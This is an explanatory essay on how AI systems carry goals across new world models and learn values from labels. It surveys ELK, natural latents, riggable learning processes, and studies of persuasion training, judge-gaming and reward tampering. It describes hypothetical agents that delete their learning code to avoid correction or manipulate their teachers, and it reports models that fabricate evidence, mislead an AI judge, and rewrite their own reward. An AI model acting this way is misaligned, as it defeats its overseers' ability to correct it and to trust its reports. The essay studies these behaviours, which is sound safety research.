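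### Translating the old goal

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to carry a goal over from one model to another. The agent has a score $U(o)$ for each state $o$ of its old model and needs scores for the states of its new one. The method constructs a map $\phi$, which gives the probability that a new state $n$ corresponds to each old state. The new score is the average

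$$U'(n)=\sum_o \phi(o\mid n)\,U(o)$$

To find $\phi$, the method compares how the two models behave. Each model has a finite number of states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of what the sensors show in each state. With a good map, either model can stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action would do, translate the result back with a second map $\psi$, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model makes directly. Both models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings. The method therefore looks for the $\phi$ and $\psi$ that minimise

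$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

Here 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and $D$ adds up the KL divergences for all the starting states. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit de Blanc's description, so this version leaves it out.)

Suppose a robot's old model of a lamp has two states, lit and unlit, and the robot wants the lamp lit. Pressing the switch changes the state, and the robot's camera shows the right brightness 90% of the time. The robot then learns about electricity, and its new model has the states "circuit closed" and "circuit open". The switch and camera relate to these states as they did to lit and unlit.

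| Map | Mismatch in actions | Mismatch in sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| Closed → lit, open → unlit | 0 | 0 |
| Closed → unlit, open → lit | 0 | 7.03 |

The first map is chosen, so the robot now wants the circuit closed. Only the camera helps to choose between the maps, because the switch reverses the state under either one.

de Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best map from 10 runs matched the ends to the ends and split the middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand in the second of the four positions, the second of the five would score 1 and the third about 0.5.

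The method fails if nothing in the models' behaviour distinguishes good states from bad ones. Suppose the camera in the lamp example is broken and shows bright or dark at random. Both maps then have a total mismatch of 0, and the robot may come to want the lamp off. The same would happen with a real diamond and a perfect fake if the two behaved identically in the model. The owner cares which is which, but the method can't tell them apart because it ignores the names of states by design.

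The method also returns an answer when there is nothing to translate. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to find their sister but has no sister. The probabilities in $\phi$ must add up to 1 for every new state, so the method would still match each new state to old ones, and the agent might keep looking for whoever behaves most like the imagined sister.

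de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is too slow for large models. It assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and the search can get stuck on a poor map. In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why he had chosen KL divergence, and another thought that looking for specific algorithms was premature. Pärnpuu argues that there is no single problem to solve. Replacing atoms with protons and electrons may be fairly easy, but two models may also have no categories in common, or a concept may change its meaning with the social setting.

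### Reading the labels again

Soares suggests keeping the original observations instead of translating the old scores. The system already has methods for inferring what caused its sense data. Whenever it adopts a better world model, it could use them to identify the labelled examples again and attach the labels to what it finds. The diamond maker would go back to its photographs and measurements of diamonds, find that the new model explains them by nuclei with six protons, and count those nuclei.

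Engineers already do something similar with language models. When they switch to a new base model, they can train a new reward model on the old comparisons. A commenter on Arbital's page argues that the process that first taught an agent what a "programmer" is could teach it again under a new theory of physics. The commenter thinks the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is because it tempts people to write the definition by hand.

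Retraining gives the new model a rule that fits the old labels, but other rules may fit them too. A photograph of a diamond has many causes, including the stone, the light it reflected, the camera and the person who put it there. The system has to identify the stone as what the label refers to. It also has to find the stone in its model, which may be impossible if the model is an arbitrary program that happens to predict the camera's output. Arbital therefore suggests restricting agents to models that represent causes explicitly, but no one has shown that such models would contain a natural category for diamond.

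According to both Soares and Arbital, the main missing piece is a theory of world models with several levels. People think about an aeroplane's wings when they design its shape and about atoms when they do chemistry, and they know that the wings consist of atoms. A label such as "diamond" or "happy" belongs to a particular level. Arbital reports that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such models, even with unlimited computing power, or a formula for attaching a goal to a new model.

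Some choices would remain even with such a theory. Carbon-14 has the same chemistry as ordinary carbon but two more neutrons. The old labels don't settle whether carbon-14 counts, because the old model didn't distinguish the two. Arbital compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts that make up a human mind but not others. An agent could ask its programmers about such cases, unless it had also defined "programmer" in terms of atoms and could no longer identify its programmers in the new model.

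### What the predictor knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem, in which the agent's model contains the relevant fact but the teacher can't access it. In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and generates the video the camera would record next. People rate some of these videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the actions with the best predicted rating. Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it. The diamond would look safe in the video, so those actions would get a high rating.

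More labels of this kind wouldn't help, because the teachers see only the video. But the predictor probably has to represent the theft and the fake picture somewhere in its calculations to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would supply the training answers for situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

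At least two reporters would fit those answers. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

| What happens | Training answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays | in the room | in the room | in the room |
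| Thief takes it in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| Thief clumsily covers the camera | gone | gone | gone |
| Thief fakes the picture perfectly | none | gone | in the room |

If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues tried to find training data that would separate the two. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. Such a reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might learn faster than they do. In the final version, people would adopt the best predictive model that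 a computer could find. That model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", so people would face the problem of ontology identification again.

They also considered penalising complex reporters. A human simulator must contain a model of how a person thinks, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each concept. But those definitions get longer as the predictor's model becomes less like a person's, while the human simulator stays the same size. A penalty on computing time seemed more promising to them, because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They found a way this could fail too, but couldn't rule out a data set that would make it work.

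Each of these counterexamples shows only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, and they find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator. They also doubt that an AI will think in terms of vibrating strings while people think in terms of objects. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which a neural network does part of its reasoning in ways that match no human concept at any level.

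### Could one method settle every case?

The online essay *Implications of automated ontology identification* examines what would follow if someone found a method that, given correct labels for a set of easy cases, produces a reporter guaranteed to be safe and useful. Safe means that the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and useful means that it answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

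Suppose the easy cases are plans that use only one of the vault's devices, and the method produces a reporter that also approves one plan using two devices. The safety guarantee means this answer is correct, so engineers can add it to the labels and run the method again. They can repeat this as long as they can train a predictor whose calculations contain enough information for the next step. If they always can, they should be able to continue until every case is settled.

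The essay treats this conclusion as a reason to doubt that such a method exists. It describes a paragliding event that distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. An experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence, and the organisers had to decide which rules applied. They could have extended their categories in several sensible ways, and the choice depended on what they wanted the categories for. A method that settled every case would have to make such choices correctly when its only labels were factual answers about easy cases.

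A reply in the comments gives a sharper example, in which a robot surgeon's plan would turn a pet dog into its exact mirror image. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm, and neither would moving or rotating the dog. To avoid labelling the mirrored dog "healthy", a method seems to need some information about what people want for their dogs.

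The comments contain several good objections:

- Repeating the method can't create information. If the original labels don't settle a case, labels derived from them won't either. The reply is that the repetitions may only be steps in working out what the original labels imply, and nobody knows how much that is.
- Small errors add up. One commenter imagines a vault with 20 switches and 524,288 safe settings, of which 20 are labelled at the start. If the method is wrong once in 1,024 times, it will mislabel about 512 settings on the way.
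- The process can go on improving forever without settling everything. Suppose each round only teaches a text classifier to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Every round settles new cases, but the classifier never learns anything about harder essays.
- A reporter could answer "ambiguous". A system guarding a diamond could then choose plans under which the diamond is clearly safe, and never have to decide whether diamond dust is still a diamond. The reply is that recognising ambiguous cases also takes knowledge of people's values, as the mirrored dog shows.

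Another commenter points out that the argument begins by considering only cases with a clear factual answer, but then turns to the paragliding pilot, a case without one. This seems right, and it removes most of the paradox. A method could settle every clear case about the diamond without providing any way to extend a concept to unclear ones. The essay contains no formal proof of impossibility.

The missing information could come from a supplied list of candidate rules, as it does for the KWIK learner. This learner asks whenever its candidate rules disagree, and its answers about new cases are safe only because someone has given it a list that includes the true rule.

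### Do different learners form the same concepts?

Ontology identification would be much easier if different learners tended to form the same high-level concepts. The researcher John Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions. If "diamond" is one, an agent that learns nuclear physics should still have a concept of diamond, and its designers could attach the labels to that concept.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts must carry over. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent uses a hidden variable to explain how the parts are related. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

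- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ tells her nothing more about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

For example, Alice can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable portion of it. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing more about one portion from a distant one.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. The two parts are related only through Bob's variable, and both parts reveal Alice's, so Bob's must contain the information that determines hers. No other kind of variable has this guarantee, because Bob could use $X_1$ itself, and Alice's would then have to be a function of $X_1$ alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

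Diamond is a plausible natural latent, since any piece of a stone shows what the whole is made of. Tidiness is a poor candidate, because a tidy shelf doesn't show that the floor is tidy. The theorem also doesn't show where the concept is in Bob's model. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

They think that shared concepts are the default in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the possible meanings in mind, and researchers looking inside neural networks have found many concepts that people recognise. They also cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, which proposed that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one learned from images and another from text (the Platonic representation hypothesis). *Representation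 Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they tested whether some of the similarity arises by chance. Similarity scores can rise simply because the models are larger, or because a comparison picks the best match among many layers. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure the scores that chance alone would produce. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but remained for measures of whether two models give an item the same nearest neighbours. As models get larger, they therefore become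 more similar in which things they place closest to a diamond, but not in how far away they place those things.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself can remove the trend because of how it treats the best match among layers. They conclude that it is still an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, language models averaged 0.864 before training, when their weights were still random, and 0.612 after it. A high score can therefore come from similar architecture rather than from anything the models have learned. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed.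 *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on Gröger and colleagues to argue that the measured similarity may partly reflect random or spurious correlations instead of real convergence. It adds that even real convergence wouldn't show that the models had found a single underlying reality.

The agreement on nearest neighbours still supports retraining on the old labels. If the old and new models agree about which labelled outcomes are closest to a new one, retraining should change few ratings near the labelled examples. Ratings of outcomes far from any label are more likely to change, because the models may disagree about which label is more relevant.

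Shared concepts wouldn't solve the problem of the vault either. A predictor with a human-like concept of diamond would be easier to translate, but it would probably also have a good model of what people believe about diamonds. Training could still produce a reporter that uses the model of people's beliefs instead of the concept of diamond.

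## Agents that can influence their own labels

An agent that meets an unclear case, such as carbon-14 for the diamond maker, needs a new label from its teacher. Its actions can affect whether she gives one and what she says. A household robot could ask its owner a question when she is tired, or lock the door so that she never sees the room. If the robot can predict how her labels will change its ratings, it may have a reason to do such things.

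### Refusing to learn

Soares imagines a system that can modify itself and already gives happy-looking machines a high rating. Its world model predicts that further labels would lower this rating and that the system would then build fewer of these machines. The model also predicts that the system could delete the part of itself that learns from labels. The system deletes that part because doing so leads to a better outcome by its current ratings.

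Suppose the system is sure that the machines are worth 10 and that really helping people is worth 6. If it lets the teacher label the machines, she will call them worthless, and it will help people instead. The system currently rates that future at 6, but it rates the future where it blocks the label and builds the machines at 10.

Engineers could try to protect the learning code from changes, but Soares doubts that such barriers would hold against a system able to model itself. He would rather have the system give a low rating to any action that removes its ability to learn. When he wrote, nobody had a complete proposal for this.

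### Uncertainty about the right values

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is never sure which values are correct. It considers many candidate utility functions $U$, each of which scores a complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. It chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

$P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function given the history $h$, including any labels in it. The agent therefore judges each possible future by the values it would hold if that future came about. The online essay *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a sandwich-delivery drone, which should value going to the customer's home or workplace depending on where it learns the customer is.

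Suppose Dewey's agent thinks the happy-looking machines are equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and that real help is worth 6. Without a label, the machines are worth 5 on average, so it helps people and expects 6. With a label, it has an even chance of learning that the machines are worth 10, in which case it builds them, and otherwise it helps people for 6. It then expects 8 on average, so it would give up as much as 2 to get the label.

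This depends on using $P(U\mid h)$ rather than the agent's present probabilities. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how easily a designer can confuse the two, and thinks Dewey partly does so in his paper. An agent that made this mistake would evaluate its later choices using the even odds it assigns now. If the teacher called the machines good, it would build them, which it now values at only 5. If she called them bad, it would help people, which it now values at 6. The label would seem to be worth 5.5 on average, less than the 6 the agent expects without one, so the agent would avoid asking.

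### Steering the teacher

An agent can use the correct formula and still be dishonest. Suppose that before asking the teacher about the machines, it can show her an emotional film about them that is certain to make her call them good. If the agent's learning rule treats her label as accurate, showing the film leads to a future worth 10 and asking honestly leads to one worth 8, so the agent shows the film.

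A better learning rule would prevent this. The agent knows that the film produces the same label whatever the machines are worth, so the label is no evidence of their worth. If $P(U\mid h)$ stayed at even odds after the film, the agent would expect only 6 and would prefer to ask the honest question.

Armstrong lists subtler methods than a film. The agent could choose whom to ask, ask leading questions, or use a word in a slightly different sense from its listener. It could also choose which examples to ask about. Many people would pull a lever to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several, but would not push someone in front of the train with the same result. An agent that has to generalise from a few such cases could ask about the version that favours the rule it wants.

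An agent could also avoid asking its programmers what is good. In Armstrong's main example, based on a comedy sketch, an agent gives a 50% chance that cake is good and a 50% chance that death is, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has worked out that its programmers would say "cake", but it updates its values only when they say so. If it asks, it bakes one cake and scores 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected score of 1.5 under its current 50% probabilities.

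Engineers can't simply forbid the agent to affect its teacher because, as Soares points out, every question affects her a little. He adds that asking her to check the agent's arguments may not help, since a very capable agent could find an invalid argument so persuasive that she would judge it valid.

### Conditions for a process that can't be steered

Armstrong's first condition comes from ordinary reasoning about facts. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of something should already believe it today. Likewise, an agent's actions should not change the probability it expects, on average, to assign to a utility function. An honest question satisfies this condition because it moves the probability that the machines are good from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, with equal chances. The film violates it because the agent knows in advance that the probability will rise to 1.

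Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's choice of policy can't change the reward function it expects to learn on average. They also define a stronger property. A process is "uninfluenceable" if some fixed rule links each possible environment $\mu$ to a reward function $R$, so that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

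The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment.

Their example is a child choosing between two careers. Becoming a banker earns 10 if banking is the right goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents would say:

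| Parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| Both the same, with even odds on which | None, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each has even odds, independently | None on average, but the choice can decide the goal | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | The child picks the goal | Riggable |

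In the last case the child asks the mother and gets 10. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 9 and asking the father yields only 1. But if the same goal is used to score both choices, asking the father scores 1 point higher, whichever goal that is. An agent with a riggable process can therefore make choices that are worse by every goal it might learn.

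Keeping the average probabilities fixed doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its reward, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and loses on purpose. A condition in Armstrong's earlier paper rules this out by requiring the probabilities to stay the same given any fact, in this case the result of the toss. He wasn't sure whether that condition was too strict to be useful.

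An uninfluenceable learning process doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour either. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined on a large enough set of environments, that leads to the same best policy. The unriggable process that makes the chess agent lose on purpose therefore has an uninfluenceable counterpart that does the same. Someone still has to choose a good rule for linking environments to rewards.

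### What steerable agents did in a small test

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a simulation on a grid of 12 squares. The agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. A standard agent learned from whichever parent it asked first, and kept even odds if it asked neither.

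| Parents' answers | What the standard agent did | Reward by its own estimate | True reward | Reward of the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Walked to the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each has even odds, independently | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

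The agent knew in advance how likely each answer was. In the first case it knew what the mother would say, but its goal would not change until it heard her say it. In the second case it avoided an answer it could predict, because even odds on banking made the money worth 5.

The repaired agent learned from the answer it would have received under a fixed default policy of walking straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes there in the next hour can write its own. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

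This repair requires the agent to know what the teacher would have said in a situation that never happened. The simulated agent had the relevant probabilities from the start, but a robot that had lived with its owner for years would have to guess what she would want if it had never arrived. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent". They think any process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem for retraining on new labels, which helps to correct a value model's mistakes but also gives the agent a chance to influence those labels.

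### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong's 2015 paper also describes an agent that has no reason to resist a change of values. When its ratings change from $u$ to $v$, it receives a compensating constant:

$$v-E(v\mid \text{change})+E(u\mid \text{no change})$$

In the first example, the agent expected 10 by its old ratings and would get 6 by its new ones. With the constant, accepting the label is worth 6 − 6 + 10 = 10, the same as blocking it, so the agent gains nothing by deleting its learning code. It also gains nothing by steering the teacher towards values that are easier to satisfy, because the constant cancels that advantage.

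Indifference also has drawbacks. The agent has no reason to keep its learning code working, and it might build helpers that lack such code. It will also give up any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain according to its present ratings.

### When the teacher's values really change

An uninfluenceable process needs a fixed fact about what the teacher values. But people's values change, and an AI system can contribute to the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents this by giving a person a cognitive state $\theta_t$ at each time $t$, where each state has its own reward function $R_{\theta_t}$. The designer then has to choose which of these reward functions to use to evaluate each action.

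In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100.

If each action is scored by Bob's values at the time, three exposures total +100, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time work roughly this way. If only Bob's final values count, a single exposure is enough to make conversion worthwhile, because the converted Bob approves of it in retrospect. They compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback for chatbots, where people judge a response after reading it and the response may have influenced their judgement.

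Using Bob's original values protects him here, but if engineers had collected his labels after he became a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracies and try to revive his interest if it faded. Serving a person's original values can also make them miserable. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his life as a poet scores −10 per step by his new values.

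Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and none avoids both problems. One uses the values the person would have developed without the system, which gives the system no reason to help people improve their values beyond that. Another uses a single privileged set of values, such as those the person would have if better informed, but someone has to choose that set. Shortening the period over which the system adds up rewards removes some reasons to influence people and creates others. Clickbait, for example, brings immediate reward but loses users' trust later, so only a system that counts later rewards has a reason to avoid it.

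Their most cautious objective allows a policy $\pi$ only if every reachable version of the person would prefer it, or be indifferent, to a system that does nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where switching to any other passing policy can't help one version of the person without hurting another. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing, so he is safe but the system is useless.

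The numbers alone don't determine which influence is acceptable. The −100 and +100 could equally describe a man who dreads his first run and comes to love running, and many people would want a system to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory that settles such cases.

### Models trained to win over a juror

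In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models by rewarding them for how far they changed an evaluator's mind. They used 1,221 games based on historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and kept 100 for testing. The trained model played a prosecutor and was supposed to argue only from a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played the juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

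The stubborn juror started at 0.1, so the largest possible change was 0.9. Training raised the average change from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Without further training, the models also invented more claims in two other settings, house sales and nutrition.

Persuading the juror didn't always require dishonesty. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favour it over invention. Not all the fabrication was deliberate deception. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising invented claims as false, even when Wei and colleagues asked about them outside the role of prosecutor. An agent can therefore learn to mislead its evaluator without planning to, whereas Dewey's agent would work out in advance that the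 film would benefit it.

The best remedy they found combined instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest strategies. Training the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably help.

The prosecutor resembles an agent steering its teacher in one important way, because its reward depended on what the evaluator came to believe. But its task was always to persuade the juror to convict, so its reward never depended on the truth. The juror's answers also didn't teach the prosecutor new values. The juror model stayed the same between games, so it couldn't undergo a lasting conversion like Bob's.

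An agent's skill at persuading one evaluator may carry over to others. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained to persuade one receiver model also became more persuasive to two others. Replacing the evaluator after training might therefore not undo the effect.

### Misleading a judge of quality

Evaluators who judge quality can also be misled. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of a chatbot's responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for instance, the use of vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%, and the use of true statements to mislead rose by 4.1%. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on simulated users' approval could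 learn to manipulate particular users in ways that standard tests may miss.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each answer, and the reward was the share of its eight votes that accepted the answer. The judge did not see the correct answers, but the researchers could check its verdicts. It was not updated during training. As training continued, the judge accepted the solver's answers more often, but the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less.

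They then trained the same model to play a second role, a critic who argues to the judge that the solution is wrong and earns whatever reward the solver loses. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers. But the critic had the same incentive as the solver to mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful explanation.

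This case is closer to learning from labels than the courtroom is, because the judge was trying to label answers correctly. But the solver could only exploit mistakes the judge was already prone to make. It could not change what the judge wanted or stop the judge from voting.

### Rewriting the reward

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that comes nearer to the self-modifying system Soares imagined. Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment, although nobody had trained them to. Further training to be harmless, or not to cheat on the earlier tasks, didn't eliminate the behaviour.

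The models changed the reward itself in less than 1% of attempts, and the review notes that ordinary training may never include such a series of tasks. They may also have had a different motive from the system Soares describes, which removes its learning code to protect the outcomes it already rates highly. These models changed the reward after practising other ways to cheat.
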